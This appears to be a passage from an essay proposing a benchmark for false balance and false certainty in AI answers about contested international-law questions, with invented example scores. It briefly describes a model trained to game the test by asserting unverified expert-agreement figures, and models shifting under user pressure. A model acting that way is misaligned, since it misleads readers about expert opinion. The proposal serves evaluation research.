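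Real users also demand a yes or a no, and a model can give one without false certainty. If asked whether humanitarian intervention is legal, it could reply, "No, according to most governments and international lawyers, though Britain and some scholars disagree." A test for false certainty has to distinguish this answer from "No, and nobody serious disputes it," but Adas and colleagues would record both as "no".

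### Questions with known answers about opinion

A better test would begin with legal questions that specialists have labelled by how settled the answer is. For example, they could label the law on annexation as settled, humanitarian intervention without the Security Council's approval as illegal in the view of a clear majority, and strikes on an armed group in a weak state as split. The specialists should agree on the labels before any model answers, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a result. Questions that depend on values need a different method.

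The test should include similar numbers of settled, majority and split questions, because a model that always gives a firm verdict can score well on settled questions, and one that always presents two equal sides can score well on split ones.

Each question also needs a *reference distribution*, the best available estimate of how qualified opinion is divided. For legal questions, researchers could survey everyone who has recently published on the use of force, in several languages, and ask whether current law allows the action. Respondents should be able to say that the law is unsettled. The researchers would also need a separate record of what governments have said.

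If no survey exists, a panel of specialists could estimate how opinion in their field is divided. The panel should include both restrictivists and expansionists, and each member should estimate what their colleagues think rather than argue for their own view. The result would be a range, such as 70 to 90 out of 100.

### Asking readers what they learned

The researchers would then give each model's answers to ordinary readers. Each reader would see one answer and estimate how many of 100 specialists hold a particular view, much as Koehler asked participants about 20 further economists. Readers should also rate how much the specialists agree overall, because Koehler found that the two measures can differ. Another group would read something unrelated, to show what people believe before reading an answer.

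Readers are necessary because a grader that checks only the wording would miss how people misread phrases such as "very likely".

Suppose the survey found that 80 of 100 specialists consider an operation illegal. This figure is invented, as are the others in this example. The scores would be:

- false balance = reference − reader's estimate, if the estimate is between 50 and the reference
- false certainty = reader's estimate − reference, if the estimate is above the reference

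If the reference is 80, a reader who estimates 55 shows 25 points of false balance, and a reader who estimates 98 shows 18 points of false certainty. A reader who estimates 30 has put the majority on the wrong side, which is a different mistake and should be counted separately. If the reference is 50, any difference counts as false certainty, because an estimate that is too high or too low makes one side look stronger than it is.

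The scores for false balance and false certainty should stay separate. If half the readers say 55 and the other half say 98, their average is 76.5, only 3.5 points from the reference of 80. The answer would look nearly perfect although it misled every reader. Scored separately and averaged over all readers, it gets 12.5 points of false balance and 9 of false certainty.

The table gives invented results for three models with different habits.

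| Type of question and reference | Always sets out two equal sides | Always gives a firm verdict | Reports where opinion lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled (98) | Readers say 55, false balance of 43 | Readers say 97, false balance of 1 | Readers say 94, false balance of 4 |
| Clear majority (80) | Readers say 55, false balance of 25 | Readers say 98, false certainty of 18 | Readers say 76, false balance of 4 |
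| Split (50) | Readers say 50, no error | Readers say 90, false certainty of 40 | Readers say 54, false certainty of 4 |

A test made only of settled questions, like the climate and vaccine questions in Cheon's main results, would rank the firm model first.

The test would need many readers. In Cook's climate experiment, one balanced article lowered estimates by about five points, and individual estimates seem to have varied by roughly 20 points around the average. With that much variation, researchers would need about 250 readers per answer for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the effects of two answers. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so the test should use several answers to each question.

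A developer might train a model to do well on the test by adding "about 80 of 100 specialists agree" to every answer, whether or not anyone had counted. Reviewers should therefore also check the claims and sources in each answer. They could ask readers to name the minority's main reason, which readers could not do if the answer gave only a number.

When a question depends on values, testers cannot check an answer against the number of experts who hold each view. Anthropic says it wants Claude to describe each side's views on such questions in ways that side would recognize and support, which suggests a different test. Supporters and opponents of a right of humanitarian intervention, for example, could each judge whether an answer described their own views that way.

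### Swapping the states' names

A model might report the law accurately on average while favouring some countries. To detect this, researchers could describe the same facts but change which state is involved. In one version, an armed group based in an invented country attacks Russia three times, the country's government cannot stop it, and Russia bombs the group's camp. The other version replaces Russia with the United States. The facts should be invented because a model's training data already includes who did what in real wars.

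Lawyers are split on such strikes, so suppose the reference is that 50 of 100 specialists would call the strike illegal. If readers of the Russian version estimate 75 and readers of the American version estimate 45, the country's name has changed the impression by 30 points. A third version with two invented countries would help show which name caused the shift.

A country's name can imply legally relevant facts, such as a treaty with another state or a veto in the Security Council. Russia and the United States both have a veto, which makes them a fairer pair than Russia and Ukraine. A lawyer should check that there are no other legal differences.

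The same questions can also test how a model responds to pressure. Researchers could have the user support the strike, oppose it, or object repeatedly over five turns, and add one article by a partisan of either side. The model may change its tone or explain a different argument first, but readers should come away with about the same estimate of expert opinion in each case.

### How far to trust the graders

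Large groups of readers are expensive, so developers will want a model to do most of the grading. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 agreed 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

High agreement between graders is less impressive when most pairs pass, and the six models' average score was about 90%. If two graders each passed 90% of the pairs at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. Graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

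The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check in which GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one said little more than that the issue was complex and people had different perspectives. Claude, grading the same pairs, failed them for lack of substance. A developer using GPT-5's standard could therefore reward empty answers to questions about humanitarian intervention.

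The new test's grading model should predict what readers will say, such as "most people who read this will estimate 60". Researchers can check those predictions against real readers' responses to a sample of answers. They can repeat the check for each new model tested, because a grader that predicts well for one style of writing may predict poorly for another.

### Who sets the reference

Whoever sets the reference decides what counts as an error. A developer that chose its own reference could pick figures its model already matches. A government that buys models could press for figures that favour its foreign policy. Independent lawyers would be a better choice, but such a group can easily leave out whole regions, as the International Law Association's committee did.

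Anthropic has asked three outside organizations, including a think tank at Vanderbilt University, to help review how its models handle free expression and political conversations. A similar arrangement could work for legal questions if the reviewers came from many more countries and legal traditions, and if they published their method and the reasons for each label. They should keep some questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

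The score should account for uncertainty about the reference. If the panel can only narrow the number of specialists who hold a view to between 70 and 90 out of 100, any estimate in that range should count as correct. The reader who said 55 would then show false balance of 15 points instead of 25, and the reader who said 98 would show false certainty of 8 points instead of 18. The panel should have to justify the width of its range, because a very wide one could make every model score well.

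Two well-chosen panels might also disagree. If one set the reference at 70 and the other at 90, an answer that left readers at 80 would show 10 points of false certainty against the first reference and 10 points of false balance against the second. Publishing both results would be more honest than averaging the references to 80 and reporting no error.

A reference also goes out of date, and models could make that harder to notice. If developers train models to say that 80% of specialists hold a view, and young lawyers learn the subject partly from those models, the next survey may find 80% again because the models influenced the respondents. Researchers could ask respondents how they formed their opinions and compare lawyers who rely heavily on AI with those who don't. They should also repeat the survey after a major war or court ruling, and drop any question whose reference they can't update.
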